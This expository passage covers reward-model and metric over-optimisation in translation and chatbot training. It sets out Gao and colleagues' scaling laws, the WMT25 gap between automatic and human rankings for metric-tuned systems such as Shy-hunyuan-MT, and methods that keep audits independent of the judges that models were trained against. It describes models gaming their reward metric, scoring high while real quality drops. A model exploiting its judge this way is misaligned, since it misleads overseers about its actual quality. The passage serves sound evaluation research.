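The best-known measurements of this effect come from chatbots, where the judge is called a reward model. Reward models and translation metrics serve a similar purpose. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) compared the translation metric CometKiwi with two leading reward models on a difficult test of picking the better of two translations. CometKiwi was older and much smaller, but it did about as well for German and better for Chinese.

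In 2022, Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how true quality changed as a model trained against an imperfect judge. Asking people at every step would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. It labelled the preferred reply in up to 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised a chatbot against the smaller models, and checked the results with the large one.

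They described the true gain R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's word probabilities have moved from where they started. For choosing the best of n replies, the formula is

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it is

R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly real quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces those gains. Both depend on the judge. When training has barely changed the chatbot, the first term dominates and quality rises. As the chatbot changes more, the second term dominates and quality falls, while the smaller judge's score usually keeps rising.

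Invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 give a rough idea of the scale when choosing among n replies. With these values, the true gain peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 replies. The true gain is 1.19 with 128 replies, 1.25 at the peak and 1.16 with 60,000. Most of the gain comes early, and the curve is fairly flat around the peak, so stopping somewhat too soon gives up little of the gain.

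Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They also concluded from the decline in true quality that the smaller judges' errors must have been of a worse kind than those in the first example, which were independent of quality and followed a bell curve. With errors like those, true quality could never have fallen.

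*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods like DPO, which have no separate judge. It used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. A simple parabola in d fitted about as well, so the evidence that quality rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for the exact shape of the curve.

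The curves also support a more optimistic view, because they rise at first. Moderate optimisation against a metric often brings real gains in quality, as it did in Liu and colleagues' human comparisons, with Kovacs and colleagues' ensemble, and for the large TranslateGemma in most language pairs. A developer who refused to use metrics in training because they can be gamed would lose these improvements.

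How far the gains go depends first on the judge. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger judges and judges trained on more comparisons led to higher true quality. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. The chatbot's size mattered surprisingly little, as a model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at nearly the same distance from its starting point as one with 1.2 billion.

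Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as in CoRAL's reward for review comments. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't produce better replies at a given distance from the starting model, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of annotation limits the gain, which Gao and colleagues had not managed to express as a formula. Apart from constants, the largest achievable gain is

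√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons the judge learned from and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. As long as K is the smaller of the two, optimising harder brings real improvement. Once K exceeds log M, the annotations contain no more information to exploit, and further optimisation can only chase the judge's errors. In the mathematical model behind the formula, this upper limit holds however cleverly the developer trains the judge.

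They tested the formula by training judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. The formula explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in true gain. As in 2022, the annotator was a program, so the labels lacked the systematic blind spots of human annotators.

If the formula carries over to expert annotation, extra data increases the achievable gain only slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises log M from 9.2 to 11.5 and the achievable gain by about 12%, and the developer has to optimise further to get that benefit. The developer can't use the formula to calculate exactly when to stop optimising a particular system, because the constants differ between systems. Nor can they rely on the judge's score, which tends to keep rising after quality has peaked. To find the peak, they need people to rate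 outputs from several stages of training.

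## Automatic and human rankings at the 2025 translation contest

Developers had tuned many of the systems in WMT's 2025 translation contest with metrics closely related to those used for the automatic ranking. Human annotators then rated the leading systems, so the two rankings can be compared. The contest covered 30 language pairs, or 31 if Serbian counts once for each alphabet, and annotators rated translations for 16 of them. Kocmi and colleagues compared 60 systems. Entrants submitted 36, and the organisers added 24, mostly general language models such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The "constrained" class admitted only openly licensed models with at most 20 billion parameters.

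### How AutoRank combined five scores

The organisers called their automatic ranking AutoRank. For most language pairs, it combined five scores:

- xCOMET-XL and MetricX-24, learned metrics that used a human reference translation.
- CometKiwi-XL, a learned metric that works without a reference.
- Ratings by two language models, GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, also without a reference. The organisers prompted them with GEMBA-ESA, a set of instructions modelled on the ESA scheme.

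These scores have different scales. The organisers therefore averaged each one over the whole test set and converted a system's average to

(system's score − median score) / (best score − 25th-percentile score)

If the median on some metric is 0.60, the best score 0.66 and the 25th percentile 0.56, a system with 0.63 gets (0.63 − 0.60) / (0.66 − 0.56) = 0.3. With the more usual divisor, the distance between the best and worst scores, one very bad system could push all the others' converted scores close together. The organisers averaged the five converted scores with equal weight and rescaled the averages so that the best system got 1 and the worst got the number of systems.

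A system's AutoRank value can therefore differ from its place in the ranking. For English to Czech, Gemini came second with a value of 3.4, because the leader was well ahead at 1.0. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, where nobody had established that the other metrics were reliable, the organisers used only chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts whole words.

### How Tencent trained its system

The leader was Shy-hunyuan-MT, which the Chinese company Tencent built from a language model with 7 billion parameters. Tencent Hunyuan's *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes how Tencent trained the public version. The company first trained the model on general and translated text, then fine-tuned it on about 3 million translation pairs, including past WMT test sets and translations by DeepSeek V3, a much larger model from another Chinese company. It then trained the model further with reinforcement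 learning.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, give the reward for the contest entry as

0.2 × BLEU + 0.4 × xCOMET + 0.4 × DeepSeek V3's rating

The model writes a group of translations of the same text. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each translation's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four translations earn 0.51, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.91, the best gets +1.41 and the worst −1.41. If they earn 0.70, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.72, the best and worst get the same values as before. So when all the translations are about equally good, a small quirk of the metric can change the model as much as a serious error would. A penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this effect.

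Tencent used the reward a second time. The trained model wrote five candidate translations of each text, and another model, trained with the same reward, picked one or merged them. Most of the scores in AutoRank had a relative somewhere in this process:

| Score in AutoRank | Related score in Tencent's training |
|---|---|
| xCOMET-XL | xCOMET-XXL, a larger version, as a reward |
| GPT-4.1 and Command A with GEMBA-ESA prompts | DeepSeek V3 with prompts adapted from GEMBA, as a reward and a data filter |
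| CometKiwi-XL | CometKiwi, as a data filter |
| MetricX-24 | None reported |

Even MetricX was not fully independent of xCOMET, since it was trained on many of the same WMT annotations and probably shares some of xCOMET's errors.

Tencent's own tests had a similar weakness. On an expanded version of WMT's 2024 test set, the public model scored 0.859 on xCOMET-XXL and Gemini scored 0.825. But xCOMET-XXL was one of the rewards used to train the model. The fine-tuning data may also have included some of the test texts, since Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the contest entry on WMT data up to 2024. On Flores-200, another public test set, Gemini led 0.930 to 0.911 for translation out of English.

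### Where human raters placed it

Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in AutoRank for every pair except English to Bhojpuri, where it was 21st of 35. Its rank in the human evaluation varied much more. In the table, a range such as 8–12 means the ratings could not reliably separate the system from its neighbours. The rankings include the human translation as an entrant wherever there was one.

| Language pair | Place by human rating | Score | Best other machine |
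|---|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| English to Korean (MQM penalty) | 1–3 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| English to Czech | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| English to Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 2–3 | 91.8 | 92.9 |
| English to Chinese | 2–4 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| English to Serbian | 2–4 | 92.2 | 94.2 |
| Japanese to Chinese (MQM penalty) | 3–7 | 6.1 | 4.4 |
| English to Ukrainian | 4–5 | 88.4 | 90.3 |
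| Czech to German | 4–7 | 87.2 | 90.7 |
| English to Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| English to Maasai | 6 | 4.8 | 9.8 |
| English to Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 19 | 1.7 | 94.9 |

Gemini was the best machine, or tied for best, in 14 of the 16 language pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT also translated very well for its size, whatever effect its training had on its metric scores. It was the best constrained system in 10 pairs, and its average rank from human raters was third among the machines, behind Gemini and GPT-4.1. Human raters also scored it above DeepSeek V3 in 11 of the 14 pairs where they rated both, although DeepSeek had supplied some of its training translations and part of its reward.

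Tencent Hunyuan advertises its first place in 30 of 31 language pairs in the automatic ranking. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) released that ranking in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* to help entrants write their papers, and warned that human evaluation would supersede it. Zheng and colleagues claim an AutoRank of 1.0 in all 31 pairs, but their table gives 11.5 for Bhojpuri. The table also lists a chrF++ score of 40.6 for Shy-hunyuan-MT on that pair. In the preliminary ranking, 40.6 is Gemini's score and Shy-hunyuan-MT has 28.8.

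### Explanations for the gap

Kocmi and colleagues write that the discrepancy "may be due to" the use of xCOMET-XXL and DeepSeek V3 in training. Elsewhere in the paper they state the general effect without hedging. Neither Tencent nor the organisers report human ratings of the system from before reinforcement learning, which would test this directly.

The separate scores for English to Czech support the organisers' explanation. All three learned metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first, by a clear margin on xCOMET (0.639 against 0.574 for Gemini), but neither of the two language models did. By the average of the language models' ratings, the top six translation systems were Gemini, GPT-4.1, Shy-hunyuan-MT, DeepSeek V3, Cohere's entry and an entry called Wenyiil. Human raters ranked the same six at the top in the same order, except that they put GPT-4.1 sixth. With equal weights, the three learned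 metrics outweighed the two language models, which were closer to human opinion.

Extra tests that other researchers contributed to the contest support the same conclusion. One test used CometKiwi to score translations of informal Reddit posts. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first in that test for Icelandic, Russian and Serbian, but between second and seventh in the tests of terminology, grammar and gender for the same languages.

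Language coverage may explain some of the weaker translations. Tencent's list of languages for the public model does not include Icelandic, Estonian, Serbian, Bhojpuri or Maasai. But the system did poorly in Japanese, which is on the list, and well in Serbian. The researcher who re-annotated 40 Serbian documents found errors in 7.0% of the system's words, a lower share than in any of the other eight translations checked except Gemini's. Poor coverage also can't explain why AutoRank put the system first for Icelandic, where human raters scored it 14 points below Gemini. The metrics must have failed to detect how weak its Icelandic translations were.

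Egyptian Arabic is mostly a separate problem, because annotators gave zero to translations in Modern Standard Arabic. Nine of the 18 machine translation systems they rated scored below 4 out of 100, including some general models that the organisers simply prompted. Gemini scored above 80 on three kinds of text and 0.9 on news, presumably because it translated the news into Modern Standard Arabic.

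The learned metrics did not penalize translations for being in standard Arabic. xCOMET gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 0.388 and GPT-4.1 0.265, although human raters scored them 3.2 and 77.0. The GPT-4.1 judge, whose prompt named the target language, gave them 75.0 and 84.1. The second score was for its own translations, but it rated Gemini's slightly higher. AutoRank would have overrated fluent standard Arabic here even if nobody had trained a system on a metric.

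The automatic ranking for Maasai used none of the learned metrics, but Shy-hunyuan-MT still came first in it and sixth with human raters. BLEU, which is related to chrF++, made up a fifth of the system's reward. However, all the scores were so low that the order hardly matters.

The two rankings also covered different texts. AutoRank used the whole test set, while annotators saw the half on which the systems' translations differed most. For speech, the metrics compared translations with an automatic transcript that contained mistakes, but annotators could watch the video. These differences could move a system by a few places in either direction, but they don't easily explain why AutoRank ranked the same system first in nearly every language pair.

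### Other systems that used metrics

Besides Shy-hunyuan-MT's drop, Kocmi and colleagues note similar shifts for other entries, at least some of which used metrics in training or to choose between translations. Eleven teams reported using MBR decoding.

Kaze-MT is a clear case because its developer did no training. For Japanese to Chinese, the system used existing language models to generate 512 candidate translations, then selected one using three quality estimation metrics, including MetricX-24 and a version of CometKiwi. It ranked 4th in AutoRank and between 8th and 13th in the human evaluation.

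Cohere built its entry by training Command A further on preference pairs and then using MBR decoding with MetricX to choose among up to 20 candidate translations. Annotators rated both the entry and the original Command A in eight language pairs. The entry had a better AutoRank in all eight and a better human score in six. For English to Czech, the human score rose from 76.4 to 82.6. The human score fell in the other two pairs. For Czech to German, it fell from 86.8 to 85.6, although the entry placed second in AutoRank. For Egyptian Arabic, it fell from 74.0 to 34.6, although AutoRank improved from 8.6 to 4.1.

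The results were similar for Google's entry, GemTrans, which its developers trained from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 using translation metrics as rewards. In the five language pairs where annotators rated both models, AutoRank improved in all five and the human score improved in four, though only slightly in some. In the fifth, English to Czech, the human score fell from 75.6 to 73.2.

There are exceptions. Algharb, an entry that combined reinforcement learning with MBR decoding, came fourth in AutoRank for English to Chinese but first with human raters. In2x, which also used MBR decoding, fell from second in AutoRank for English to Japanese to between 9th and 16th with human raters, largely because of one amateur story. Two chapters of that story made up all the literary text. A plain average of In2x's scores on the other three kinds of text would put it fourth among the machines. The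 same calculation moves Shy-hunyuan-MT only from seventh to sixth.

### A judge that entrants had trained against

The organisers knew before the human evaluation that some entrants had optimised for the metrics in AutoRank. They included GEMBA-ESA partly to reduce the advantage of systems that use learned metrics to choose among candidate translations. But as Kocmi and colleagues noted in the preliminary ranking, some teams had used GEMBA-ESA directly as a reward. GEMBA's prompts are public, so any developer could adapt them, as Tencent did with DeepSeek V3.

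The judges still seem to have been somewhat useful, based on the Czech and Arabic results, possibly because Tencent's judge was a different language model from the two in AutoRank and had its own errors. That protection would be weaker if developers trained against GPT-4.1 itself. Another weakness was that both AutoRank judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, were also contestants.

### Which systems people rated

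The organisers used AutoRank to choose which systems annotators would evaluate, and human evaluation could correct AutoRank only for those systems. For each language pair, they took the eight constrained systems with the best AutoRank, then added the best-ranked remaining systems until they had about 18. The systems left out kept their automatic ranking as the official result.

If AutoRank favours systems tuned on metrics, some good systems without such tuning may have been excluded from human evaluation. IRB-MT, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model that revised its own translations and had no further training, was nearly excluded. For Egyptian Arabic, it ranked 22nd of 37 in AutoRank and was included only because some places were reserved for constrained systems. Human raters ranked it seventh, far above Shy-hunyuan-MT. Five systems with a better AutoRank than IRB-MT received no human ratings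 for that language pair, so it is unknown whether their translations were good.

Fifteen language pairs, including English to German, Hindi and Turkish, had no human evaluation, so AutoRank was their only ranking. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all 15.

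## Keeping an audit independent while using what it finds

An organisation that has paid for thousands of annotations can train on some and test on the rest, as long as the developers don't learn about the test cases in some other way. Each available safeguard works against a different kind of leak.

### Splitting the annotations before anyone reads them

Suppose a company pays for annotations of 2,400 translations and wants to keep 400 for its audit. It should pick the 400 at random and restrict access to them before its developers read any of the records. If the developers read everything first, they may notice that the model keeps mistranslating polite openings and write extra training examples on that point. Although the model would never train on a held-out record, it would get extra training on faults found in the audit set but not on faults missing from the 2,400 translations.

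The company should split data like WMT's by source text or, better, by document, rather than record by record. Otherwise, nearly every text in the audit set would also be in the training set in other translations, with the errors marked. With marks like these, Finkelstein and colleagues' specialised judge agreed with a professional nearly twice as well. In red-team records, one attacker may have contributed hundreds of variations on a single trick, so it makes sense to hold back all the attacks by certain people or of a certain kind.

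The company gives up a sixth of its training data this way. A held-out case that reveals a serious fault is a harder problem, because the developers have to fix the fault and the auditor then has to replace the case. She can replace cases less often by reporting totals, for instance that the model complied with 12% of requests for help with fraud, without handing over the requests.

Splitting the data does not help detect errors that the annotators tend to overlook, because the same people annotated both parts under the same guidelines.

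### Splitting by year

Researchers can't withhold annotations that are already public, so those who use WMT's data often split it by date. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, reserved the MQM annotations from 2020 to 2022 for training metrics and those from 2023 and 2024 for testing. Readers can easily check a split like this, and the test texts are newer than the training texts. The drawback is that researchers can't train on the most recent annotations, which describe the mistakes of the best systems.

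The split also works only if developers follow it. MetricX-25 and the AutoMQM judge used to train TranslateGemma were trained on MQM marks up to 2023, so the 2023 data can't fairly test either one, or a translation model trained on their rewards. A general language model may have been trained on every annotation published before its training data ended. The test year therefore has to be later than any data used to train the model, its base model, and any judge whose scores were used to train it.

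One year's data also depends on which systems competed that year. In the data from 2023 and 2024, Shayegh and colleagues found that in 26% to 33% of system pairs, one system was more accurate and the other was more fluent. The variance of the systems' average scores was three times as large for accuracy as for fluency, so metrics that mostly track accuracy did well. If next year's systems are all accurate and differ mainly in fluency, the metric that scored best on the old data may be a poor choice.

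### Sealing the test

WMT (2026) protected its 2026 contest for automatic judges unusually well against leaks, because the human ratings didn't exist yet when entries were due. Entrants received the texts and translations on 23 July and had to submit their judges' scores by 2 August, while the organisers expected the human ratings in about September. A public leaderboard let entrants check that their files worked, but it compared entries only with substitute ratings that the organisers had computed with simple metrics. Each entrant could upload at most ten times and had to settle on no more than two systems.

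Entrants still had ten days with the texts. They could have used a stronger model to rate the test translations and trained their own judge on its ratings, which would fit the judge to those texts without revealing any human ratings. *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gowda, Gaido et al., 2026) describes a stricter arrangement in WMT's contest for compressed translation models. Entrants could tune on test sets from earlier years, but they submitted complete working systems, which the organisers ran on held-out WMT26 data. This is a lot of work for the organisers, and it isn't possible with a commercial model offered only over the internet, because the auditor has to send the texts to the company's servers.

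An audit loses its protection once its data is published. WMT held its conference at the end of October 2026, and by November *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report from Tencent on its newest translation models, used WMT26 as an ordinary public benchmark. Tencent also tested its new automatic judge, TransRubric, on the human ratings from the contest for judges. TransRubric scored 0.832 on a combined measure of agreement, and the best official entry, which used the same underlying language model, scored 0.830. The official entrants had not seen the human ratings when they built their judges. Tencent ran its test after the ratings were public, when a developer can try any number of versions of a judge, so a lead of 0.002 means very little.

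### Why a test set wears out

A developer can overfit to a test set without seeing its cases, just by using the scores to choose between versions of a model. Suppose 100 versions all make 3.1 errors per segment on average, and each version's score on the audit set is off by about 0.25 in either direction. If these deviations are independent, the luckiest version will score about 2.5. A developer who releases that version and reports its score is claiming an improvement of 0.6 errors per segment that doesn't exist.

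The damage is worse when each test result guides what the developer does next. The developer tries a small change, keeps it if the score improves, and tries another. Changes that do nothing will look helpful about half the time, and the developer keeps the ones that happen to fit that particular test set.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated this in *The reusable holdout*. They generated random data with 10,000 measurements per record and a label unrelated to any of them, so no method could do better than 50%. A simulated analyst picked the 500 measurements that seemed most predictive in both the training data and the held-out data. The resulting classifier appeared to be right more than 60% of the time on the held-out data.

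Their remedy puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst may study the training data freely, but can only ask the program for averages, such as how far a judge's scores are from the human ratings. The program then does the following:

1. It computes the average on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise, it returns the training average.
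3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. Once the budget is used up, it stops answering.

If the threshold is 0.5 and a judge is off by 2.9 points on the training data and 3.1 on the held-out data, the program returns 2.9. The analyst learns only that this figure was about right. Another judge overfits, and is off by 1.4 points on its training data but by 3.0 on the held-out data. The program then returns something like 3.05, which reveals the overfitting and uses one unit of the budget.

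The noise keeps any single held-out record from having much effect on an answer, so the analyst can't gradually learn the peculiarities of those records. Most questions don't reduce how much the held-out set can be reused. In theory, the set has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of questions, though it must also be larger if many answers exceed the threshold. When Dwork and colleagues repeated their simulation with this program between the analyst and the held-out set, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%.

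This method would be less useful for an audit with a few hundred ratings. The threshold hides small differences that developers often want to know about, and the guarantees require far more data than most audits have. The method also needs answers that a program can compute. That suits testing judges, because the translations and their human ratings stay the same while the judge changes, but a new version of a translation model produces new translations that nobody has rated yet. WMT's ten uploads and substitute ratings are a cruder version of the same idea but much easier to run.

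### Fresh ratings at WMT26

New human ratings of new translations deal with most of these problems, and also with metrics that a developer has trained against. Such ratings are rare, partly because they are expensive. Zouhar and Kocmi (2026), in *Pearmut*, found that 55 of 82 papers on translation models from 2025 reported no human evaluation.

In 2025, the organisers of WMT's general translation contest still used AutoRank to decide which systems people would rate. In March 2026, Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, announced that people would rate every system and that automatic metrics would no longer thin out the field. The contest's own page, WMT (2026), lists further changes:

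| | WMT25 | WMT26 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems rated by people | About 18 per language pair, mostly chosen by AutoRank | All, except obviously broken ones |
| Translations shown at once | One | Three |
| Ratings per system | The same for each | More for the leading systems |
| Automatic ranking in advance | Published | None |
| Human reference translations | For most rated pairs | For many pairs none, otherwise often corrected machine output |

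The programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page gives the findings paper the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", so the organisers evidently went through with the two main changes to the ratings. "Contrastive" means that annotators apply ESA to several translations of the same document side by side. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested this on English to Japanese with 12 models and found that it took less time and gave less noisy scores than rating translations one by one. It seems plausible that a mediocre translation scores better next to two bad ones than next to two good ones, so organisers need to vary which systems appear together.

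"Dynamic" means weaker systems get fewer and fewer ratings as the evaluation goes on. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) work out the theory in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, though WMT may have used a different variant. In one of their methods, annotators first rate every system on a few texts. After that, a system's chance of getting the next rating is inversely proportional to its current rank. With 20 systems whose ranks stay the same, the leader would get about 28% of these ratings and the last system 1.4%. The researchers prove this division is optimal if all systems' scores are equally noisy and mistakes at the top of the ranking matter most. In simulations with WMT data, it ranked the top systems more reliably than an even division did.

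Because the leading systems are rated on more texts, they may also be rated on harder ones. The researchers correct for this by treating each score as the sum of the system's quality, the text's difficulty and random noise. They estimate the first two from the existing ratings, then fill in the missing scores.

Unlike in 2025, human ratings decide which systems get more attention, and this is the important change for the audit's independence. Under the new procedure, a system like IRB-MT, which AutoRank had nearly excluded, would start with the same number of ratings as every other system. If it were unlucky in its early ratings, it would be rated less often for a while, but its chance of being rated would never fall to zero. The drawback is that scores in the lower half of the table become less precise.

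The decision not to publish an automatic ranking in advance also removes the temptation to advertise the results. Tencent advertised its first places in the 2025 automatic ranking despite warnings from Kocmi and colleagues.

### New texts scored by a familiar judge

Cohere's report on its translation model, *North Small Translate*, illustrates how a new test set can reduce the risk of contamination without new human ratings. Cohere measured the model's progress on WMT25 during development, then used the WMT26 texts for its main comparison with other models. WMT released those texts on 18 June 2026, and translations were due by 2 July. That left hardly any time to train on them, so contamination is unlikely to explain the results.

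The score, however, came from a language model prompted with GEMBA. Cohere had also used GEMBA to filter its training data, keeping only translations that scored above 70, and had used a language model as a judge to supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. On WMT26, North Small Translate scored 83.6 with GEMBA, while Command A+, a general model built on the same foundation, scored 76.5. On an expanded version of WMT's 2024 test set, North Small Translate scored 80.6 with xCOMET and Command A+ scored 81.0. The texts differ and xCOMET has its own faults, so the gain measured with GEMBA may well be closer to the truth, but checking this requires human ratings.

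Tencent's Hy-MT3 has the same weakness. Tencent developed TransRubric to measure progress and guide the model's development, then used it as the main metric. On WMT26, the largest Hy-MT3 model scored 12.6 points higher than its predecessor on TransRubric and 5.7 points higher on GEMBA, which used an OpenAI language model. Points on the two scales aren't quite equivalent, but the GEMBA figure is the better one to rely on.

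### Separate teams and disclosure

If the people who build a model also run its audit, they can pick favourable texts or stop collecting ratings when the results look good, perhaps without meaning to. Using a separate team prevents this, but it costs more, and the auditors know less than the developers about where the system is weak. The annotators and metrics also have to be separate, because two teams that buy ratings from the same agency and use the same judge will miss the same errors.

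Complete separation is hard in a small field. Tom Kocmi organises WMT's general translation task and is also the lead author of Cohere's report, which discloses the conflict of interest. WMT26 lists Cohere, Google and Tencent among the supporters of its test translations and human evaluation, and all three had systems in the 2025 contest. There is no sign that any of these companies influenced the ratings. But organisers know the planned types of text and the rating procedure before other entrants do, which may give them an advantage even when the conflict is disclosed.

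Disclosure is more useful for metrics, because a reader who knows which metric shaped a model can give less weight to that metric's score. It requires little of developers beyond revealing some details of their method. WMT now accepts only entrants who fill in a questionnaire about their system. Such a questionnaire isn't much use unless it covers every way a metric can shape a model: as a reward, as a filter for training data, as a way to choose between outputs, and as a way to decide which version of the model to keep.

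An entrant's disclosure also has to cover the model they started from. WMT26 recommends building on the open systems from the year before, including Tencent's Hunyuan, and provides a tutorial for it. Tencent had trained its 2025 entry with xCOMET as part of the reward. Someone who trains that model further can truthfully say they never used xCOMET, but the model's xCOMET scores will probably still be too high.

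Ratings from WMT26 give another reason to be wary of that metric. In the official results that *Hy-MT3* reprints, the largest xCOMET scored 0.681 on the combined measure of agreement with human raters, while chrF, a simple character count, scored 0.746. Training against xCOMET may have made it less reliable, but the WMT26 texts also came in long segments with special instructions, and older metrics can't take those instructions into account.

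### Correcting a metric with a small human sample

An auditor can use a biased metric safely if she measures its bias. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply a statistical method called prediction-powered inference to translation. In its simplest form, the estimate is

metric's mean over all outputs + mean of (human score − metric score) on a rated sample

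Suppose a system has translated 10,000 segments.

1. The metric scores all 10,000 and reports an average of 2.0 errors.
2. The auditor picks 400 segments at random, and professionals rate them.
3. On these 400, the professionals find 1.1 more errors per segment than the metric does.
4. The auditor adds this gap to the metric's average and gets 2.0 + 1.1 = 3.1 errors.

The correction works however bad the metric is, even if the developer trained the system to score well on it. The metric will then miss more of the system's errors, and the gap on the rated sample will be larger. But the auditor needs a separate rated sample for every system, because a gap measured on an ordinary system would be far too small for one trained to score well on the metric.

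The metric must not have learned from the 400 ratings. If it had memorised them, it would reproduce the professionals' scores on those segments while still missing 1.1 errors on each of the others. The gap would be zero and the estimate would fall to about 2.0. The calculation would also make this wrong estimate look very precise, because the metric would match the human ratings exactly. The auditor could still catch the problem by averaging the professionals' ratings alone, which would give 3.1. Partial memorisation is harder to notice. If the metric had learned half of the gap, the estimate would be 2.55, and with a small sample the difference from 3.1 could be mistaken for chance.

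The 400 also have to be a random sample. WMT25's annotators rated the half of the test set on which the systems differed most, and a gap measured there might not apply to the other half.

The full version of the method multiplies the metric's scores by a weight, λ, in both parts of the formula. With λ = 1 it is the calculation above, and with λ = 0 the metric drops out and only the human ratings count. The best value depends on how closely the metric follows the human scores. With that value, the estimate is never less precise than one from the human ratings alone. If the metric has scored many more outputs than people have rated, the share of human ratings it saves is roughly

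(correlation between human and metric scores)²

A correlation of 0.6 reduces the number of ratings needed by 36%, so 400 ratings with the metric are as informative as 625 without it. When the auditor is comparing two systems, the relevant correlation is between the difference in their metric scores and the difference in their ratings on the same text.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested the method on six sets of WMT ratings from 2022 to 2024. They treated the full set of human ratings as the truth, then simulated having only 20 to 200 of them, plus metric scores for 800 other segments, 1,000 times for each setting. The 95% confidence intervals based on GEMBA's scores alone contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. Corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time, as they should, and were always narrower than intervals from the sampled human ratings alone.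 MetricX narrowed them considerably more than BLEU did.

The WMT26 results allow a rough guess at the saving with current judges. The correlation between score differences was 0.74 for TransRubric and 0.54 for the largest xCOMET, according to Tencent's report. Squaring these gives savings of 55% and 29%. The real savings are probably smaller, because these correlations pool many pairs of systems, and a judge can easily tell that a very good system beats a very bad one.

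With few ratings, the standard test for whether one system is better than another can raise too many false alarms. Gao, Sicilia and Shi offer an alternative that randomly flips the signs of the differences. It produces fewer false alarms but is less likely to detect a real difference. They don't model disagreement between annotators. Their correction moves the metric towards the annotators' judgments, so it can't fix errors the annotators miss.

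### Dividing an annotation budget

How many annotations to hold back depends mainly on how precise the audit has to be. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one, equals the standard deviation of the ratings divided by the square root of their number. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 5 points, 400 of them give 5/20 = 0.25 points and 2,000 give 0.11. The last column in this table assumes 124 seconds per rating, the average in a small test that Zouhar and Kocmi ran with ten bilingual annotators:

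| Held-out ratings per system | Standard error | Standard error of the difference between two systems | Hours of rating per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 3 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 14 |
| 2,000 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 69 |
| 8,000 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 276 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many ratings, so each additional rating reduces it less than the one before. Whether 400 are enough depends on the difference the auditor hopes to detect. For English to Italian, TranslateGemma lowered the MQM penalty from 2.5 to 1.8. Under the table's assumptions, 400 ratings would barely establish this difference of 0.7, which is twice the standard error of 0.35, while 2,000 would leave little doubt. For English to German, the penalties were 2.2 and 2.3, and the auditor would need about 20,000 ratings per system to be reasonably sure which was better.

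The table's figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if every rating were independent. Segments from the same document tend to be easy or hard together. If the 400 segments came from 40 documents of ten segments each, with a correlation of 0.1 between ratings within a document, they would provide only about as much information as 210 independent segments. An auditor therefore learns more by rating a few segments from each of many documents.

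It is also pessimistic because two systems that translate the same texts can be compared text by text, which removes much of the noise. Gao, Sicilia and Shi found that, for English to Russian in 2022, rating the two systems on different texts would have nearly tripled the variance, so the auditor would have needed almost three times as many ratings. For English to Chinese in 2023, she would have needed only 16% more.

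A larger audit also leaves fewer annotations for training. If 10,000 annotations are available to train a judge, holding back 2,000 instead of 400 leaves 8,000 for training instead of 9,600. If the formula by Aouad and colleagues carries over to expert annotations, the achievable gain falls by only about 1%, while the audit's standard error falls by more than half, so holding back 2,000 is worthwhile when annotations are plentiful.

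A small set of annotations may not be enough to train a judge. The judges that Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained in 2022 needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than guessing. A company with 1,000 annotations might as well keep nearly all of them for the audit and use an existing language model as its judge, with a few examples in the prompt. Today's models probably need fewer comparisons for training, so the threshold may be lower now.

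Cohere's experience also suggests that human error marks are often more useful for auditing a model than for training it. When Cohere trained a model to detect translation errors on human annotations alone, it did only marginally better than the untrained baseline, possibly because the annotations were inconsistent. Cohere then used error marks from a strong language model instead. These are cheap and plentiful, but a model trained on them will also learn the stronger model's mistakes, and Cohere needs human ratings kept out of training to detect those mistakes.

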